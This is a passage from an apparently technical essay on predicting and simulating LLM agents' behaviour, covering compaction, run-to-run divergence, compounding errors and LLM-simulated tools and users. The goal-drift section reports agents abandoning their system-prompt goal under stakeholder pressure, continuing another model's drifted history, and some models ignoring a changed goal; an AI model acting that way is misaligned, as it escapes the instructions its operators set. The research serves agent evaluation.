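Bjarnason and colleagues left the effect of compaction to future work. *TraceLab* (2026), which analyses recorded sessions with coding agents, reports compaction in 9.7% of sessions overall, 4.5% of those with Claude and 18.4% of those with Codex. Sessions with any compaction averaged 3.7 rounds of it. Most sessions therefore have no compaction, like those Bjarnason and colleagues studied, but the longest ones do.

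Two identical runs can also diverge when their context is compacted. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* tested this directly by having four open models summarise the same conversation ten times with the same instruction, using conversations of 4,000 to 96,000 tokens. It measured how close the ten summaries were in meaning by cosine similarity, which memory systems also use to match notes with queries.

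| Model | Similarity of summaries, 4,000 tokens | Similarity, 96,000 tokens | Variation in length, 4,000 tokens | Variation in length, 96,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.78 | 0.62 | 25% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | 0.62 | 20% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.47 | 34% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.49 | 24% | 172% |

(The variation in length is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.) For every model, summaries of the longest conversations were less alike, although similarity did not fall steadily as the conversations got longer. A similarity of 0.62 can't be used to identify which facts differ, so these scores don't measure how often one summary would keep the rival's delivery date and another would lose it. The test also covered open models smaller than those behind most commercial agents.

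Two runs may also compact their contexts a different number of times. Salle and colleagues found especially large variation in GPT-5.3-Codex when it reproduced research papers with a low compaction threshold. It compacted about once every 15 to 25 steps, so longer runs had more compactions. The longest runs spent most of their time repeating the same tests and rereading files. So one copy of an agent could be working from its third summary while another copy, given the same task, had finished after its first.

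### Self-divergence as the baseline

Suppose the supplier gets the manufacturer's full record up to step 40 and simulates the rest of the episode, and the simulated agent's tool calls differ from the real agent's in 60% of trials. If two real continuations from step 40 differ in 50% of trials, most of that disagreement would have occurred even with a perfect simulation. Only the extra 10 percentage points are evidence of a fault in the simulation.

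An agent's self-divergence is how much two real runs differ when they have the same inputs. It is the right baseline for judging a simulation because even a perfect simulation, with the same chance of each possible outcome as the agent, would differ from the real episode by this much on average. That difference comes from the agent's own randomness, so it isn't an error in the simulation.

The baseline has to match the simulation in every other respect. If the simulation starts at step 40, the real runs must start there too, since runs that start from the beginning have more time to diverge. The real runs also need the same temperature and tools as the simulation. Luan and colleagues' reruns on the live web, for example, would be a poor baseline for a simulation that uses recorded tool replies.

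A simple subtraction can still mislead. Take an agent that accepts 70% of offers at random, and a simulation that accepts every time. Two real runs disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, while the simulation disagrees with a real run in only 30%. The simulation looks better than a real run, even though it has the acceptance rate wrong. To catch this, an evaluator also has to compare simulated runs with each other:

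gap = 2 × D(simulated, real) − D(real, real) − D(simulated, simulated)

Here D is the average disagreement between two runs of the kinds named. In the example, the gap is 0.60 − 0.42 − 0 = 0.18. For a choice between two options, it always equals 2(r − s)², where r is the real acceptance rate and s is the simulated one, so it is zero only when the rates match. (Statisticians call this quantity the energy distance.)

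Even a perfect rerun would match this agent's decision less often than a constant guess of "accept", because a single rerun adds its own randomness to the agent's. A forecaster who ran the perfect simulation 100 times would see that "accept" was the better guess, so self-divergence doesn't limit how well someone can predict a decision.

Measuring these differences takes repeated runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that if two compaction settings are compared with one run each, the difference in results may be chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point difference in success rate takes about 9 passes through the 500 bugs for each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Comparisons between a simulation and the real agent also need repeated runs.

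The manufacturer could do these runs, at some expense, but the supplier can normally measure only how much its own simulated runs differ from each other. If 95 of its 100 simulated agents accept the offer, the decision may be easy, or all 100 may lack the same quote for $41.50.

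## How small differences grow over many steps

Suppose the supplier learns about the $41.50 quote and improves its simulation until each step has a 99% chance of matching the real agent's, as long as all earlier steps matched. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after the first mismatch.

### When a single mismatch is final

If each step matches with probability q, the chance that all K steps match is q^K. With q = 0.99, that chance is 55% over the purchasing agent's 60 tool calls, 37% over 100 steps, and 0.7% over 500.

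Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula for the chance that a model completes a long task without a mistake. Solving it for the number of steps at which that chance falls to s gives

K = ln s / ln q

If the simulation matches the real episode at each step with probability q = 0.99, the chance of a complete match falls to about one half after 69 steps. At q = 0.999, this takes 693 steps, so raising q by 0.9 percentage points allows about ten times as many steps.

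The formula assumes the chance of a mismatch is the same at every step and that nothing can undo a mismatch. The second assumption is correct for a token match or a strict action match, because two records that differ at step 5 can never become identical again. It is usually too pessimistic for a decision match. For example, if the real agent reads the credit report and then checks the stock, and the simulated agent does these in the reverse order, both have the same information after two steps.

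### When a simulation can get back on course

A slightly richer model allows for this. Call a simulation "on course" if its chances of taking each later action are about the same as the real agent's. (They are never exactly the same after a detour, because the detour stays in the context.) At each step, a simulation that is on course leaves it with chance e, and one that is off course rejoins it with chance r. If a_k is the chance of being on course after k steps, then

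a_{k+1} = (1 − e) a_k + r (1 − a_k)

In the long run, departures balance returns, so e·a = r(1 − a), which gives a = r/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, a is 0.1/0.11, or 91%. The table keeps e at 0.01 and varies r.

| Chance r of rejoining at each step | On course after 60 steps | On course after 500 steps | Average number of steps off course, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.7% | 15.2 |
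| 0.01 | 65% | 50% | 12.8 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 91% | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 98% | 1.2 |

With r = 0.1, the simulation of the purchasing agent has a 91% chance of being on course when the agent decides, but only a 55% chance of having matched every step. An off-course simulation can still reach the same decision, so the decisions would agree more than 91% of the time, or about 95% if half of the off-course simulations did so. This fits Khatchadourian's agents, whose decisions agreed far more often than their tool paths.

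Some departures, however, are permanent. An agent can't unsend an email that offers $41, and the supplier's reply will shape the rest of the negotiation. Suppose that one departure in ten is permanent and that the simulation can recover from the others as before. The chance that it is on course is then 87% after 60 steps and 58% after 500, so in a long episode a few permanent departures can do more damage than many temporary ones.

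All of these figures assume that the simulation matches the real episode at the start. If a supplier doesn't know the manufacturer's price cap, its simulation is wrong from the first step and may contain nothing that could correct the error.

### Adding up the divergence step by step

Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If P is the real agent's distribution over trajectories and Q is the simulation's, it is

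KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_τ P(τ) log₂ [P(τ) / Q(τ)]

This is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the chain rule:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_k (average, over real histories, of KL(P_k ‖ Q_k))

Here P_k and Q_k are the two distributions over step k, given the same history up to that point. Suppose that at a typical step the real agent searches for quotes with probability 90% and emails the supplier with probability 10%, while in the simulation these probabilities are 80% and 20%. The divergence at that step is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.2) = 0.053 bits. Sixty such steps add up to 3.2 bits, so the simulation typically assigns the real trajectory about a ninth of the probability that the real agent does.

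The divergence at each step has two parts, one from the model's response and one from the environment's reply. If the simulation runs the same model with the same settings and initial context, all the divergence comes from the environment's replies. In the supplier's simulation, both parts contribute because the instructions are also wrong.

The chain rule also works if we take the decision first and the rest of the trajectory afterwards:

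KL(trajectories) = KL(decisions) + (average KL of everything else, given the decision)

The last term can't be negative, so the decisions diverge no more than the trajectories do. The 3.2 bits might come entirely from the order of lookups, in which case the simulation would have exactly the right acceptance rate.

But the divergence between trajectories must be very small to guarantee a good forecast. If the total divergence is at most 0.029 bits, Pinsker's inequality implies that the acceptance rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. Spread over 60 steps, that is about 0.0005 bits per step, roughly a hundredth of the divergence in the example. A simulation with a larger divergence may still predict decisions well, but the supplier would have to compare decisions to find out.

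### What the hidden state costs a forecaster

Log-loss is −log₂ of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gave that outcome 50% loses 1 bit, and one who gave it 90% loses 0.15 bits.

Let A be the agent's next action, V everything the outsider can see, and H the hidden state. An insider who sees both V and H forecasts P(A | V, H), and an outsider makes some forecast Q(A | V). On average, the outsider's extra loss is

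average of log₂ [P(A | V, H) / Q(A | V)]
= average of log₂ [P(A | V, H) / P(A | V)] + average of log₂ [P(A | V) / Q(A | V)]

The last term is a relative entropy, so it is never negative and equals zero when Q(A | V) = P(A | V). The outsider's best forecast is therefore the average over the hidden states that fit what it has seen. Even that forecast leaves the other term, the conditional mutual information I(A; H | V), which measures how much the hidden state reveals about the action beyond what the visible record shows. The outsider can reduce this term by gaining access to more of the agent's state, but not by using more computing power.

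In the earlier example of agents either bargaining or preparing to switch, the best outsider forecasts a 62% chance of acceptance and has an average log loss of 0.96 bits. An insider who can read the plan forecasts either 90% or 20%, and has an average loss of 0.57 bits. The difference of 0.39 bits is the mutual information between the plan and the decision.

How much uncertainty the hidden state adds depends on how much it affects the action, not on how large it is. A choice between accepting and rejecting carries at most 1 bit of information, so the 93,000 tokens that the supplier can't see add at most 1 bit of uncertainty at the final step. If the supplier learned that the instructions cap the price at $30, the remaining unseen tokens would add almost none.

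An outsider who watches each action as it happens also learns about the hidden state. Suppose the price cap is the only hidden fact and the outsider starts with 16 equally likely values for it, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. By the chain rule for mutual information, the extra losses across all steps can't total more than 4 bits, whether the episode has 60 steps or 600. The total has no such limit if the agent keeps receiving tool results that the outsider can't see, because each one may add new uncertainty. The supplier sees only the agent's emails, so it would learn slowly even about the price cap.

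Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained simple classifiers to judge, from the record of a finished customer-service episode, whether the agent had succeeded. Given only the actions and the replies to them, the best classifier ranked a random success above a random failure 91.0% of the time. Adding the model's reasoning did not improve this (90.6%), and the reasoning alone gave 88.6%.

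The comparison covers one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, on one benchmark. It also uses complete episodes, and an agent's actions have usually revealed its plan by the end. Halfway through, when the purchasing agent has found the rival's quote but not yet acted on it, its reasoning could be much more informative.

### Error bounds from imitation learning

Engineers who train a robot to copy a human expert face a similar problem. The robot learns from situations the expert encountered, but a mistake may put it in a situation the expert never met. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that such errors can compound and derived a bound on the total error that grows with the square of the number of steps.

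Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound in a simple form. Suppose that the imitator picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert meets, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

imitator's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + K²ε

The bound εK² grows with the square of K because the first mistake can happen at any of K steps and may spoil up to K steps. With ε = 0.01 and K = 60, the bound is 36 bad steps out of 60.

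This is a worst case, but errors can indeed grow this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts the next item in a sequence from the previous one. It errs with probability ε when it reads the correct previous item. When it reads its own output instead, the expected number of mistakes is

K/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(K+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

For ε = 0.01 and K = 60, the formula gives 12.8 mistakes, compared with 0.6 when the program always reads the correct item. The r = 0.01 row of the earlier table has the same figure because the formula describes a predictor that is equally likely to leave the correct path and to return to it.

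A better bound needs stronger assumptions. Let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself gets into, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

imitator's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uKε

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the damage grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. With u = 2, the extra cost in the example is at most 1.2 units rather than 36. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as K, and the advantage disappears.

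A simulation of an agent is the imitator, and the real agent is the expert. An obvious way to test the simulation is to give it real histories and check how often it picks the real agent's next action. This test measures the ε in the quadratic bound, so a simulation that scores 99% can still drift far from the real agent's behavior when it runs on its own.

To measure the other ε, the tester has to put the real agent into histories that the simulation produced and see what it does. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues propose, uses this idea. It runs the imitator, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the imitator reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. The manufacturer could do this with its own agent, but the supplier cannot query it.

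Both bounds assume that the imitator and the expert act in the same environment. When a simulation also invents the tool replies, as in the next section, those replies add errors that neither bound covers.

### Models that make more mistakes after seeing their own

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy stays constant over a long task. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

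All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first step. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce about the same result, but the model's actual accuracy started near 100% and fell as the task went on.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Neither increasing model size nor having models write out their steps prevented it.

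In the rejoining model, self-conditioning makes e and r vary. An agent that has left its course becomes more likely to stray further. An outsider who simulates the agent with a clean history will therefore overestimate its accuracy once it has made several mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. These models' training rewards success, which may make them less likely to continue patterns they see. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have started each turn fresh. If removing it protected the models, newer commercial models that keep their earlier reasoning by default could be more susceptible.

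When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, the models that didn't reason stayed accurate for longer. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last value. Compaction could have a similar effect on an agent if the summary leaves out its failed attempts, and two runs that had diverged might then become more alike.

Adding numbers is very different from negotiating a purchase, so the researchers also looked for the effect in more realistic work by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates because nobody could rerun the failed episodes without the early mistakes.

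### Taking over another agent's history

An agent can also pick up a wrong goal from its context. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profits, while messages from stakeholders urged them to put the environment first. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, gradually shifted towards the stakeholders' goal over 30 steps, but the newer models hardly deviated from the system prompt's goal.

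The researchers then gave the newer models the history of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure in their own runs, carried on in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

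Part of the problem was in the fund and not in the text. Menon and colleagues measured drift by the fund's holdings:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

In a version where the goal changed partway through, most models invested new money correctly after taking over. They still scored badly because they kept the environmental stocks they had inherited, even though the instructions told them to use the whole budget. A simulator that copied the conversation but not the portfolio would miss this failure.

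*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), the earlier study that introduced the trading task, investigated why agents drift. In one test, the researchers replaced the first phase of the episode with a long message repeating a single token. In another, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random sentences. Agents drifted more in the second test. The researchers take this as evidence that agents drift mainly because they continue patterns in the history, and less because the original instructions are far back in the context.

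Recovery also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first and the pressure was to put the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift afterwards. The researchers think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, though the models may also have had preferences about the goals themselves. The emergency room had five runs per condition and the trading task had ten, which is too few for small differences between models to mean much.

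In a further test, each model worked towards profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched.

An outsider who knew only the current instructions would therefore have predicted GPT-5.1's behavior correctly in most of these tests and Qwen3-235B's incorrectly. Running fresh copies would not have revealed the difference, because both models followed their instructions when they started with a clean context.

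### Which steps settle the outcome

Let p_k be the chance that the purchasing agent will accept the offer, given everything that has happened up to step k. A step can raise or lower this chance, but the expected change is always zero, since any change we could predict would already be part of p_k. It follows that the changes at different steps are uncorrelated. At the end the chance is 0 or 1, so

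p₀(1 − p₀) = Σ_k (average of (p_k − p_{k−1})²)

The left side is the total uncertainty at the start, and each term on the right is the part that one step resolves. Suppose the agent accepts 70% of such offers, so the total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. At step 12 it searches for rival quotes. One time in three it finds a good one, and the chance of acceptance falls to 30%. Otherwise the chance rises to 90%. That step resolves (1/3) × 0.4² + (2/3) × 0.2² = 0.08, or 38% of the total. A simulation that gets this search wrong will often get the decision wrong, while a mistake in a routine stock check may not matter.

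Estimating p_k requires many continuations from the same point, as in Shah's method. Gill and colleagues did this for the last step of AgentClinic, a medical task in which an agent interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. For each model, they took 20 cases with 10 runs each, in which some runs had succeeded and others had failed. They restored the context just before the diagnosis and had the model give the diagnosis ten more times.

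| Model | Runs where all ten diagnoses were right or all ten were wrong | Runs where three to seven were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For the first three models, the last step often determined whether the diagnosis was right. In roughly a sixth to a third of runs, even someone with the full record of the interview could not have known the outcome in advance. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the interview nearly always determined the outcome, so the difference between its successes and failures must have come mostly from earlier steps, such as the questions it asked and the tests it ordered.

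The first column overstates how often the model repeated itself, because ten different wrong diagnoses count as agreement. It also leaves out some runs that were nearly settled, because a model that is right 95% of the time will get ten out of ten only 60% of the time.

In other tasks, the outcome becomes clear before the episode ends. Gill and colleagues trained a small network to compare an unfinished episode with completed successes and failures on the same task, and to make a prediction only when its confidence was high enough. At a confidence threshold of 90%, it made early predictions for 45% of the customer-service episodes, and 84% of those predictions were correct. On a benchmark of function calls, it made early predictions for 37% of episodes, and 90% were correct. In the medical task, it usually made no prediction, and the predictions it did make were close to chance.

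The manufacturer could build such a predictor from its agent's past negotiations, if it had enough similar ones with known outcomes.

The same research partly supports the idea that many detours are harmless. Giving the network information about the order of the steps made its predictions on customer-service tasks worse, and shuffling the steps hardly changed the accuracy of a version trained with that information. The agent's actions and their results evidently mattered more than their order. But order did help predict GPT-5-mini's results on function calls, where the best classifiers used short sequences of steps.

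## Letting a language model stand in for tools and users

The supplier can't search the manufacturer's quote database, so when its simulated agent asks for rival prices, a second language model often writes the reply. Researchers use this method to train and test agents without rebuilding every database and website they might need. The same model can also play the people the agent deals with.

### How a tool simulator works

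A tool simulator receives the tool's description, the history so far and the agent's call, and writes a reply in the tool's usual format. In the earlier notation, the real environment draws its reply from E(R_k | s_k, G_k), where s_k is the state of the outside world. The simulator draws from a distribution of its own,

Ê(R_k | d, history, G_k)

where d is the tool's description. The true state s_k is missing from this formula, so the simulator has to guess whatever the reply depends on.

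*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that checks each tool call before replying to it. Ordinary code first checks that the tool exists and that the call has the right arguments in the right format. A language model then looks for mistakes that such rules miss, such as "Apple Inc." in a field that needs the ticker symbol AAPL. If the call passes, a model writes the reply. The simulator then updates a short written record of the simulated state, which it reads before writing the next reply. For example, if the record lists three apples in the cart and the reply confirms that one was removed, the simulator changes the count to two.

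In a test, the code caught every formatting error, but the models caught only 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning. So a simulated tool will sometimes accept a call that the real one would reject.

Gecko lets an agent rehearse a task before it uses the real tools. On one set of multi-turn tasks, rehearsal raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61% to 72%. With rehearsal but no state record, the rate was 68%.

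### Plausible replies and actual replies

Suppose the simulated purchasing agent searches for quotes on 10,000 valves. The simulator might return three firms with realistic names, delivery times and prices of $42.60, $43.10 and $44. The manufacturer's real database contains a quote of $41.50, which is not among them, but an expert in industrial purchasing might see nothing wrong with the simulator's reply.

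Many tests of tool simulators measure whether replies are plausible or useful, which is easier than measuring whether they are correct. Zhang and colleagues note that they had no correct replies to compare Gecko's with, so they tested it indirectly. They had a language model judge GPT-4o's attempts at a set of tasks, which the benchmark's own software had already marked as successes or failures. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successes with replies from the real tools and 91.3% with Gecko's. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases. The simulated replies therefore contained most of the information the judge needed, but the test doesn't show how many of them matched the real ones.

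The researchers advise against using Gecko to replace tools that depend on hidden databases or fast-changing systems. For airline and retail tasks, they let the agent's read-only tools query the benchmark's real databases and simulated only the calls that change something. This is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but it wouldn't help the supplier, which doesn't have that read access.

### Whether simulated actions work in the real environment

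A stricter test takes the actions an agent chose inside a simulation and carries them out for real. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with simulators that they had trained on recorded episodes, 40,000 from each of three structured text environments and 70,000 from WebShop, the online shopping benchmark. Seven agents attempted tasks in the real environments and in the simulated ones. The researchers then replayed the actions from the simulated episodes in the real environment and computed

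consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the agents in the real environment

The table gives averages over the seven agents for a simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Environment | Next reply exactly right | Success in the real environment | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 96% |
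| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 67% |

The accuracy of single replies was a poor guide to how well whole episodes transferred to the real environment. The simulator reproduced fewer replies exactly in TextWorld than in WebShop, but its TextWorld episodes transferred much better. In TextWorld, a reply can be worded differently from the real one and still describe the situation correctly. In WebShop, the simulator has to invent search results, and an agent that picks an invented product can't buy it in the real shop.

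For GPT-4o, the ratio in WebShop was only 56%. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio rose to nearly 100%. Most of the shortfall evidently came from a few initial facts that no simulator could have known.

Individual outcomes can differ even when the ratio is high. GPT-4o succeeded in 58.0% of the real household tasks, and 57.4% of its simulated action sequences succeeded when replayed, for a ratio of 99%. If the two sets of successes were unrelated, the outcomes would agree on only about 51% of tasks. For GPT-4.1, the ratio exceeded 100% in two of the environments.

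The simulators also worked less well for agents unlike GPT-4o, which had supplied their training data. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, tended to try things GPT-4o wouldn't. In one comparison on the science tasks, GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 49% with a simulator trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's episodes and 81% with one trained on 1,000 episodes from each of four other agents. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratio fell from 92% to 82% with the broader data. The poor results for unfamiliar agents are worrying for auditors, because a simulator is likely to be least reliable when the agent does something unusual.

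### Episodes that succeed only in the simulation

Few outsiders have tens of thousands of recorded episodes, so they are more likely to instruct a general-purpose model to act as the environment. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, compared this approach with their own more elaborate simulator, Trace2Env, on 100 household tasks and 40 science tasks.

| Environment | Simulator | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed |
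|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Instructed model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Instructed model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In the household environment, the instructed model produced a success rate close to the real one, but almost none of its simulated successes would have happened in the real environment. Checking only the overall rate would therefore have made the simulation look excellent.

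In one episode, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues with "put", a command ALFWorld doesn't support. The instructed model replied that the box was in place. The rest of the episode was consistent with this false reply, and the agent finished the task. In the real environment the command has no effect, so the agent would still have been holding the box. Trace2Env reported that nothing had happened. When the agent checked its inventory and asked for help, Trace2Env's replies showed that the agent still held the box and listed the valid command, "move".

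Trace2Env starts from recorded episodes of the real environment (40 for ALFWorld). A model turns them into what Long and colleagues call a worldbook, which contains the available actions, the kinds of fact that can change, examples of real replies, and general rules inferred from the recordings. During a simulation, the software keeps two records of the current episode. One lists what is now true, such as where each object is, and the other lists what has happened. Keeping these records separate from the worldbook stops the simulator from treating a file as present because it existed in an earlier recording. If the record of current facts doesn't mention something, the simulator treats it as unknown rather than absent.

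For each action, a model looks up the relevant material and proposes a reply and a list of lasting changes. A program tries the changes on a copy of the state, checks them against the worldbook's rules, and accepts or rejects the proposal. For example, deleting a file may produce no visible output, but the deletion is recorded, so a later attempt to open the file fails as it should.

The recordings may contribute more than the record-keeping. In a separate test, a language model scored single replies from 0 to 100 for qualities such as accuracy and realism. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, the average was 69.5 with plain instructions, 70.8 with the record-keeping alone, 74.4 with the worldbook pasted into the instructions and 75.9 with everything. Record-keeping probably matters more over a whole episode than in a single reply, but the household and science tests didn't measure the two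 effects separately.

The supplier has no recordings of the manufacturer's systems. It could build a worldbook from its own purchasing software, which would teach the simulator how such software generally behaves but not what the manufacturer's systems contain.

### How many changes a simulator can follow

A simulator can get the state wrong because it lacks information or because it reasons badly. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests the reasoning alone by giving the simulator all the information it needs. Each of the 400 test cases, drawn from 167 simulated business systems and similar environments, supplies the exact state before a tool call, the call itself and the tool's code. The simulator has to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state. The benchmark compares both with the result of running the code.

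Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the whole state right in 32.5% to 42.3% of cases. They almost never went wrong when a call changed nothing. With one change, they were right in 36% to 72% of cases, and with five changes in at most 4%. Some of these groups were small, so the researchers also built a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes:

| Changes the call makes | State right, range over seven models | State right, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reply right, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
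|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 100% | 61% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 81% | 95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 39% | 90% |
| 3 | 0–30% | 30% | 96% |
| 4 | 11–19% | 17% | 89% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 5% | 87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 24% | 89% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 8% | 45% |

Accuracy recovers a little at seven changes because some calls make many identical changes. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar counts as ten changes, but it is easier to get right than five unrelated changes because a model only has to recognise one pattern.

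The last two columns matter most for an agent that keeps working. With five changes, Gemini's reply was exactly right 87% of the time, but its record of the state was right only 5% of the time. When the purchasing agent approves an order, the real system replies "Order approved", sets the order's status, lowers the remaining budget, reserves warehouse space, and writes a log entry with the time. A simulator can easily reply "Order approved" without lowering the budget. Nothing looks wrong until the agent checks the budget ten steps later and finds that it still includes money the agent has already spent.

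Exact matching makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved a value that exists only when the program runs, such as a timestamp. In one case, a model identified all five changes but got the time wrong by 34 seconds. Such an error would rarely affect an agent's decision.

In one case, the data given to the models simulating the tool listed a task as "in progress", and the agent marked it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already complete, Gemini that another task had to come first, and MiniMax-M2.7 that the task didn't exist. Liu and colleagues think the models sometimes follow their general idea of how such software works rather than the code they have been given.

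Reasoning before the reply hardly helped, with scores of 39.0% to 43.5%. After training on about 6,000 examples, a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 45.3%, slightly better than any of the seven, but it too failed almost every case with five changes. All of these simulators had the true state and the code, and the supplier would have neither.

### Simulators written as programs

A language model simulating a tool can fail to update a value such as a budget. One way to avoid this is to have the model write a program that imitates the tool, then run the program instead of asking the model for each reply. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for applications such as Slack, Instagram and the workplace suite Lark, which are hard to test on because they need personal accounts.

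The simulated tools are based on many calls made to the real tools from test accounts. Some were deliberately faulty, with missing fields or impossible values, because documentation often omits how a tool handles errors. A model then wrote a program for each tool from the recorded calls and replies. The program reads and changes a structured file of users, messages, calendars and other data, so an event the agent creates is still there when the agent looks for it.

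To check the result, the researchers took 50 real calls to Lark's tools, half of which had succeeded, and restored the data that each call had depended on. The programs matched the real tool's success or failure in 47 cases (94%). Programs written from the documentation alone matched it in 29 (58%), not much better than chance. These programs rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, often because of restrictions that the real tool doesn't have.

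The sample is small and covers one application, and a program can correctly predict that a call succeeds while returning different text. On a common measure of word overlap, where 1 means identical, the programs built from recorded calls scored 0.74 and the others 0.23. The result still suggests that an outsider should focus on recording real calls. Anyone with a Lark account can do this for Lark, including a supplier that wants to simulate a customer's agent. But the 94% also depended on restoring the exact data before each call, and the supplier's own account doesn't show what is in the customer's calendar.

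### People as part of the environment

An agent that talks to people depends on their replies just as it depends on a database's output. In the earlier formula, a message from the manufacturer's buyer is another R_k, drawn from a distribution that nobody can write down. Many benchmarks have a language model play the user, which raises the same question of how far plausible replies differ from actual ones.

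*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. Each of the 165 tasks came with instructions for the customer, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. People and simulators played the customer with the same agent, then rated its work.

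The researchers combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100:

index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) / 6

D1 to D4 compare how simulators and people write, share information, ask for clarification and react to the agent's mistakes. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings match human ones. ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, calculated separately for easy and hard tasks.

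The best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The widest gap was in writing style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people 87.4. Simulated customers were more polite and more alike than real ones. They tended to give all their details at once and to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas people complained. This made the agent's work easier, so it succeeded more often than with human customers.

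More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and the four models trained specifically to imitate people or users scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The comparison leaves out the newest models, but these results give little reason to expect them to close the gap on their own.

The difference in outcomes was smaller than the difference in behaviour. Success rates with the DeepSeek-V3.1 simulator were off by about 12 percentage points (ECE 0.119), compared with about 8 points between groups of people (ECE 0.081).

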